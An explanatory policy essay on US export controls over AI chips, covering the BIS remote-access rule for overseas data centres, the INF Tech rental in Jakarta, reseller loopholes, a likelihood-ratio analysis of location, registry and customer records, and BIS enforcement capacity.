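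Fudan University in Shanghai and Inspur, a Chinese technology company, also had some connection to the deal. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, a US citizen born in China, also runs Fudan's AI institute. University representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Inspur owned a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The US government had blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

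Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech stayed away from military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, and BIS did not yet require a licence to send such chips to an Indonesian company. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, would have tightened the controls, but the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce it. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had vetted its partners before they received any products.

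Reports of the case disagree about where the servers were. PC Gamer says they reached China, and in September 2026 Asia Times wrote that some had been diverted there. Tom's Hardware and Fudzilla place them in Jakarta, which fits a statement by Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, that INF Tech never gets physical access to the chips. Jakarta is much more likely, since the legal question in the Journal's story was about renting GPUs that stayed in Indonesia.

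Because the servers were in Jakarta, they would have passed a location check that could have exposed them in China. A registry would have correctly named Indosat as their owner. But Indosat knew its customer was INF Tech, which had signed the contract, so anyone entitled to see Indosat's customer file could have quickly identified the user.

It is less clear whether INF Tech's contract amounted to control. The accounts don't give its length or show that INF Tech had reserved all 2,304 GPUs, and Sinha said the project would also support AI tools for Indonesia and the wider region. Still, Indosat bought the racks only after it had a customer for them, which suggests that INF Tech strongly influenced the purchase.

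### What the new rule covers

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that existing restrictions must not be circumvented through data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The rule is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

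The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. These companies are the ones that meet BIS's existing headquarters test, such as a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China. According to National Law Review, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier may need a licence even if it isn't certain that the data centre gives or will give such access.

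Dividing work between buildings doesn't keep a data centre under the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share computing work as a single pool, even if the link is only digital. The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight point out that BIS goes further in its introduction to the rule by including a customer from outside the listed countries that trains models for a company in one of them.

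The rule can apply long after delivery. If the Johor operator replaced a Malaysian tenant with a Chinese one, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia that requires a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty to get one falls on anyone who has the hardware or is responsible for it, even if they had no part in importing it. US companies that run data centres abroad get no exemption. But the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never been exported, so the same developer could rent 2,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it.

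The note about evidence is the most useful part for identifying users. To show that they don't know of a forbidden use, suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The supplier must also warn the recipient that a later change to such a use needs authorisation, according to National Law Review (2026).

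These records would contain more than the licence test needs. If a Chinese investor controls a customer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, the customer might not count towards the 12,000,000 TPP. The investor should still appear in the records, which would at least give BIS a name to investigate.

### Rentals of 700 and 2,000 GPUs

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12,000,000 threshold when it gives covered companies access to 758 H100s, or 95 full servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds the chip count to about 750.

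A rental of 700 H100s comes to 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. The Johor rental of 2,000 comes to 31.7 million, well over it. INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold, based on National Law Review's figure of 2,592,000 TPP per rack.

The smaller rental could still be restricted. The rule adds together all covered companies' access at a data centre, so renting 58 more H100s to an unrelated Chinese customer would push the total over the limit. The rental could also fall under BIS's older rule, as BIS now interprets it, if it took up more than half of the data centre's computing. The next table applies both tests to a single Chinese customer at a single, unlinked data centre.

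| H100s rented | H100s in the data centre | Share | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over half the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1,000 | 70% | No | Yes |
| 700 | 2,000 | 35% | No | No |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% | Yes | No |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't measure how much work a customer gets done. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million GPU-hours and stays under the threshold. One that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it, though it gets only 336,000 GPU-hours, about an eighteenth as much. A customer renting by the hour could also exceed the threshold briefly and drop back below it before anyone noticed.

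As chips improve, customers will be able to rent fewer of them before reaching the limit. Just 223 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs exceed 12 million TPP. The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day period

The licence requirement has an exception for data centres that provide computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, which excludes anything that generates new content. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

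This exception depends on what the chips compute, which is even harder to establish than who rents them. The same GPUs can switch from ranking videos to training a chatbot within a day, and neither a location check nor a customer file would reveal the change. A company trying to break the rule could report a real recommender system and run other work alongside it.

Data centres already serving covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they wish to continue. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS limits the licence requirement to "significant" computing power, which it apparently equates with the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

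In Johor, it isn't clear whether the operator, the owner or the reseller should apply for permission to continue, and each might expect another to do it. Applying is also risky because BIS says that companies in breach of its older rule should report themselves. A data centre that applies could be giving BIS evidence about what it has been doing since 2023.

### Does BIS have the authority?

For many years BIS held that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It reached this conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to its customer, so there is no export to control.

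BIS's best answer is that section 744.24 controls shipments of chips, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate. Export rules have long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows that the buyer will use them in, say, a missile programme. Serving Chinese companies from a data centre can be another restricted use, and the supplier needs a licence for the hardware, not for the rental.

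This argument works well for new shipments but less well for chips already installed. If the Johor operator changes tenants, nothing crosses a border, and the only new event is a service contract. BIS can reply that a change of end use or end user still counts as a transfer under the statute. WilmerHale still thinks it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule. It adds that BIS had advocated a bill to extend the law to remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed one.

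BIS's claim that its older rule already covered majority remote users is more controversial. The claim rests on the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). National Law Review objects that the rule did not expressly mention computing as a service, and that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn that they have been breaking it for three years.

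The claim is easier to defend for some rentals than for others. Indosat bought its racks after INF Tech had signed, so one can say in ordinary English that it bought them for INF Tech. It would be odd to say the same of a cloud company that bought 5,000 GPUs for general use and found a year later that a Chinese customer was using 2,600 of them. The 50% figure doesn't follow from the words "for an entity". The 2009 and 2014 positions suggested that renting was outside the rules, so a company that relied on them would have a strong argument against a penalty.

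The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule. That description fits the 12,000,000 TPP test, which is new, but it fits less well with the claim that much of the same conduct was already illegal.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. Representative Michael Lawler (R-NY) brought it to the House floor on 12 January 2026, and the House passed it, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill and its Senate companion as a way to close the cloud loophole. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Unless the Senate passes it, alone or as part of a larger bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

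The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network from a different location. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. INF Tech's use of the Jakarta servers from Shanghai would fit this definition. So would a Chinese company's use of GPUs in Texas, which the November rule doesn't cover. The definition would cover much more than rentals to large AI developers, and BIS would have to decide which kinds of access needed a licence. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns of significant disruption for cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

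The bill would settle what BIS can do in future, but not whether companies broke the 2023 rule. It might even help those companies, because they could argue that Congress had no reason to add a power that BIS already had. BIS could reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. It mainly addresses who approves a shipment, so it would leave open whether renting out a chip in Malaysia counts as an export.

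### When the data centre knows only the reseller

The November rule depends heavily on customer files, and a file can be complete and truthful without naming the user. Suppose three Singapore resellers each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, and each passes 300 of them to the same Chinese developer. The developer then has 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP, which puts the data centre over the limit. Only the developer can add up that total, because each reseller knows about only 4.7 million TPP, and the data centre's operator knows only that it has three customers in Singapore, none with a Chinese owner.

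The rule does not make clear whether a chip supplier that receives the data centre's file has "knowledge". A cautious supplier would consider the file insufficient, because the rule covers indirect access and the file names the resellers but not their customers. On this reading, BIS would presume knowledge until the supplier found out more. A less cautious supplier would point out that the note refers to the data centre's customers, and the developer is a customer of the resellers. BIS's remarks about intermediaries favour the cautious reading, but the rule would be easier to apply if it explicitly required the names of resellers' customers.

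A data centre could get those names by contract. It could require each reseller to disclose any customer with more than, say, 50 GPUs, along with the customer's ultimate parent and the dates of use. Each reseller would also have to impose the same terms on any reseller below it. The data centre could then add up the GPUs by ultimate parent and find the developer's 900. A developer that used a different front company with each reseller would still avoid detection, unless the ownership checks identified the front companies.

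Network traffic also gives the data centre some evidence that doesn't come from the reseller. GPUs training one large model exchange data constantly, which the GPUs of unrelated customers wouldn't normally do. If a reseller claims to serve 200 small businesses, but 250 of its servers are constantly exchanging data with each other, the operator should ask who is really using them. Traffic patterns wouldn't help much with smaller jobs that run separately on each server.

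BIS doesn't always have to rely on the data centre. Under the new rule, it can notify a company that sending specified items to a particular person or destination requires a licence. BIS would still have to learn about the three resellers from somebody, such as an informant, but it could then warn suppliers directly, and they could no longer claim ignorance.

Suppliers may decide the risk isn't worth taking. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report citing three people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. All four countries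 had just become subject to the separate licence requirement based on destination, so customer checks may not have been the reason for the halt.

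## What location, ownership and customer records prove together

A record is useful evidence only if it would probably look different if the suspicion were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a record is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the record if hypothesis A is true) / (chance of the record if hypothesis B is true).

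A ratio of 1 means the record gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, while a ratio of 100 means it strongly favours A. Someone's odds on A after seeing the record are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. The same record can have a ratio of 100 on one question and 1 on another.

### A verified reply from Johor

All the probabilities in this example are invented. An official picks one of the H100s declared in Johor and thinks there is a 10% chance that smugglers have taken it to China. If the chip is still in Johor, the official thinks its user is equally likely to be the developer with the Chinese parent or a local firm.

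In this example, a GPU passes the location check. A GPU that is still in Johor has a 98% chance of passing, since 2% are switched off or disconnected for innocent reasons. A smuggled GPU has a 1% chance, because someone would have to extract its key and leave it in Johor.

| Hypothesis | Before the check | Chance of passing | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
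| In Johor, used by the developer | 45% | 98% | 49.9% |
| In Johor, used by a local firm | 45% | 98% | 49.9% |

The records are strong evidence against smuggling. They raise the odds that the GPU is still in Johor from 9 to 1 to 882 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 98. But they lower the chance that a Chinese-owned company is using the GPU, in either country, only from 55% to 50%. The likelihood ratio between the developer and the local firm is exactly 1, so the records don't help determine which of the two is using it.

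*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point without numbers. It says a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

The chance that a GPU was smuggled also depends on how likely smuggling was before the check. If the GPU had failed the check by not responding, the official's estimate of that chance would have risen from 10% to 85%. In the earlier hypothetical fleet, where smugglers had diverted one GPU in a thousand, the same failure meant only a 5% chance of smuggling.

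### When one company writes all the records

To find out who the user is, the official asks the Singapore company for its customer file, which names the local firm. Suppose the file would name that firm 90% of the time if the firm was the user, and 30% of the time if the developer was. That makes the record three times as likely in the first case, so the chance that the local firm is the user rises from 50% to 75%.

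The registry's field for long-term tenants lists the same firm. Taken alone, this entry also has a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, which would make the local firm 90% likely to be the user.

That multiplication is valid only if the records are independent. The general rule is

chance of both records = chance of the first × chance of the second, given the first,

worked out separately for each hypothesis. If the Singapore company supplied both records, it would almost certainly repeat the name from its customer file in the registry, whether the name was true or false. The second factor is then close to 100% under both hypotheses, and the combined ratio stays at 3. An official who multiplied would see a one in ten chance that the developer was the user, when the evidence supports one in four. A third copy of the name, in a statement to an auditor, would raise the mistaken figure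 to 96% without adding any evidence.

If the official relies on a location report from the company's own dashboard instead of a reply timed by a trusted landmark, the location, ownership and customer records could all agree because the same person prepared them.

A bank's record of who paid the rent would be better evidence, since the bank has no obvious reason to protect the company. It wouldn't be fully independent, because a developer hiding behind a front company could pay through it.

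A customer file is far more convincing when it names the developer. Suppose the file would name the developer 70% of the time if the developer was the user, and 1% of the time, through a clerical error, if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 70, so a file that names the developer raises the official's estimate from 50% to almost 99%. A cloud company has little reason to invent a Chinese customer, since having one could cut off its supply of chips. In the Jakarta case, INF Tech's signed contract was this kind of evidence.

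### Four arrangements and three records

The next table compares four possible arrangements behind the Johor GPUs, assuming that there is a full registry and that the data centre or the cloud company keeps a customer record.

| Arrangement | Location check | Registry entry | Customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest owner: the Singapore company runs its own work | Verified | Singapore company, correctly | No outside customer, correctly |
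| Smuggled chips: the GPUs are in Shanghai | Silent, or verified if someone extracted the keys | Singapore company, wrongly if it has sold them | An invented customer, or none |
| Shell owner: X directs the company through nominees | Verified | Singapore company, correctly, but without X | Whoever rents the GPUs, but not X |
| Rented capacity: the developer uses the GPUs | Verified | Singapore company, correctly | The developer, or only a reseller |

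The location check distinguishes smuggling from the other arrangements. It is also the only record outsiders can produce without relying on the owner's word.

Only the customer record can distinguish an honest owner from one that rents to the developer, and even that record may not if the developer rents through a reseller. No record in the table can distinguish an honest owner from a shell company, so identifying a shell takes company records or witnesses, as with Megaspeed.

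In practice, one company can also combine arrangements. A shell company could rent out 1,900 GPUs and smuggle another 100, and clean results from the 1,900 would be no evidence about the other 100.

### What investigators would gain

Location checks would set an upper limit on the number of missing chips. If 1,960 of the 2,000 Johor GPUs returned valid replies, at most 40 could be elsewhere, unless someone had extracted keys. Checking every chip that supports location verification would set a similar limit for those chips, which would narrow the very wide range of smuggling estimates.

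The missing chips would also have serial numbers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that location verification would reveal which devices smugglers had taken, and which exporters and later holders were responsible. Some holders may not be responsible, since their chips could have been stolen, but investigators could start with perhaps five former holders instead of every GPU buyer in Malaysia. The list might end with the first buyer if BIS received no notice of later transfers. CNAS recommends that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which it says BIS could do under existing law.

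A company's name is less useful if the company no longer exists. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that the shell companies used for smuggling disappear. But a registry with confirmed transfers would also list whoever sold to the shell company, and that seller is more likely to still be in business and able to identify who paid.

Tracking would probably also make smuggling more expensive. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that it would make evasion harder, costlier and more likely to be noticed. But smugglers' profits leave plenty of room for extra costs. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million. A high chance of being noticed within a week might deter them, but an extra few hundred dollars per GPU wouldn't.

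Finally, the records provide a dated history. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). By then the GPUs may be scrap and the managers may have left. A log of daily replies, stored outside the company, would still show the day the GPUs stopped responding, and investigators could look for trucking, flight and payment records from the same week.

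### Too few inspectors to check at random

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips, and officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists 11 posts, and the single officer in Singapore also covers Malaysia and Australia. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the number as 25, so the page may be out of date. Coverage is thin either way, as dozens of countries have no assigned officer, according to a House bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

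In the 2024 financial year, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit after delivery, or roughly one in 10,000 (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, 2026). In response to the earlier audit, BIS fairly objected to this kind of comparison because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many of the others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The share of sensitive goods that inspectors visit must therefore be higher.

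BIS's managers learned from the auditors that 99 of the 642 visits the agency had selected over five years were still open in its system, and that 23 of those 99 had never taken place.

BIS staff choose whom to visit by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Location data could help a great deal. Suppose inspectors can visit 20 of 500 data centres in a year, and smugglers have emptied one. Choosing at random gives the inspectors a 4% chance of visiting it. If location checks narrow the search to ten data centres where chips failed to respond without explanation, inspectors can visit all ten and have ten trips left. AI Frontiers makes the same argument in general terms, and adds that BIS would still need more staff and money.

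Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes BIS's request for $450 million, including funding for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. CSIS would prioritize this kind of institutional strength because it thinks hardware requirements can't replace intelligence-based investigations.

The two approaches work better together, since a list of suspicious sites is useless if nobody follows it up. Follow-up doesn't always happen. In the audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, staff had failed to open the required investigative lead for seven of the 38 checks that BIS had rated unfavourable.

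### Costs, false comfort and rival chips

Smugglers don't fill in registry forms truthfully, so most of the compliance work would fall on honest companies. CSIS expects them to need audits, incident response plans, and constant coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Transformer reported that industry groups told a House committee in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before Congress legislated. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which would make new duties harder for companies to understand.

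None of these sources gives a cost per chip, but it would probably be highest for small owners. If a company needed one extra compliance officer at $150,000 a year, the annual cost would be $75 per GPU for an owner of 2,000 GPUs and 75 cents per GPU for an owner of 200,000.

Clean records could also make enforcement worse. If BIS stopped visiting sites that passed their location checks, an owner secretly renting to a forbidden customer would be less likely to be caught than before. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that two smuggling cases in March 2026 already involved fake compliance audits.

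Even when an inspection takes place, its rating can be more reassuring than the evidence justifies. A "favourable" rating from BIS means that the end user is complying fully with the licence and the export rules. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of them. Staff later found additional documents for 79, but for seven they couldn't find any, not even the inspector's trip report. Someone who saw only the ratings could not have told which ones had supporting evidence.

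The third objection is that buyers may choose chips that nobody tracks. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, called "ITAR-free" after those rules. He fears that chip buyers will also turn away from American products. He says, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

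The Huawei figures are weak support even if they are right. They come from a market where the United States blocks the sale of its best chips, so they don't show that a Malaysian company would give up an H100 to avoid a location check. The satellite precedent is more relevant, although treating a product as a weapon burdens its buyers far more than a timed challenge would. CSIS also cites the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying, partly because they feared American control through its software. A data-centre operator required to install a monitoring agent might have similar fears.

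For now, the lack of a good substitute limits this risk. Transformer described Chinese competitors as far behind in quality and scale, though they are trying to catch up. If buyers switched to Chinese chips, a registry of American chips could show fewer missing GPUs every year while more of the world's computing went unrecorded.

The case for location checks on exported chips looks stronger than the case against, provided the checks are light and officials use them only to look for smuggling. The objections are much stronger against a scheme that collects detailed data from every server and treats a passed check as proof that the user is acceptable.

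### From opening an inquiry to accusing a state

How much proof officials need depends on what they intend to do, and opening an inquiry takes the least. BIS opens an investigative lead when it has information that warrants finding out whether a violation occurred. Evidence that all 2,000 GPUs in a data centre had stopped responding would surely meet that standard.

BIS already separates bad results from missing ones. It rates a check as unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and this should lead to an investigation. It rates a check as unverified if the inspector couldn't complete it, for example because the company refused access, and puts the parties on a watch list for closer screening. The distinction resembles the one between a declaration that is contradicted by evidence and a chip that doesn't respond.

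BIS combined unfavourable and unverified results when it defended its work to the auditors. It said that almost 20% of its Russia and Belarus checks were "non-favorable" and that this showed they were effective. Of the 676 checks, only 38 (5.6%) were unfavourable. Another 94 (13.9%) were unverified, which may justify suspicion but doesn't show that inspectors had caught anyone.

Refusing a licence is a judgement about future risk, so BIS doesn't have to prove past wrongdoing. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can demand a licence for items that it thinks pose an "unacceptable risk" of reaching a restricted data-centre use, as National Law Review explains. The one-in-four chance that the developer was using the Johor GPUs might well be enough for BIS to refuse a licence for another 2,000. But if BIS refused licences on such evidence, three out of four of the companies refused would be innocent.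 Cremean (2025) argues in a law-journal article that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions, so those companies might have little recourse.

To convict a company of an export crime in a US court, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it broke the rules wilfully. Suppose a location log shows that the GPUs left Johor on 3 March, and the registry shows that the Singapore company owned them that day. Both records would also be accurate if the operator's night staff had stolen the GPUs, so prosecutors would need messages, payments or witnesses to show that somebody at the company knew. The same two records would prove more of an administrative case, because BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. BIS would still have to connect the company to the unlicensed move.

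The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 455 warning letters, 53 completed administrative actions and 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 financial year. The convictions included cases about guns and aircraft parts, so they don't measure success against chip smugglers.

The United States might publicly accuse a government of tolerating chip diversion. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules. Location data could show that an unusual number of GPUs had vanished from Malaysia, for example. To show that the Malaysian government tolerated this, the United States would also need evidence that officials there knew and failed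 to act, such as warnings they had ignored.

A Chinese buyer or parent company doesn't establish the other accusation, that a government directed the diversion. In the Megaspeed case, even US officials with access to intelligence disagreed about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited one of the company's executives, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations involving Nvidia unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times.

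In a dispute like this, the United States could publish signed replies from chips without exposing an informant or an intercepted message, and other governments could check the signatures themselves. Those governments would still have to trust the clock on an American landmark server, and a genuine reply from a GPU in Shanghai would not show who had ordered it sent there.
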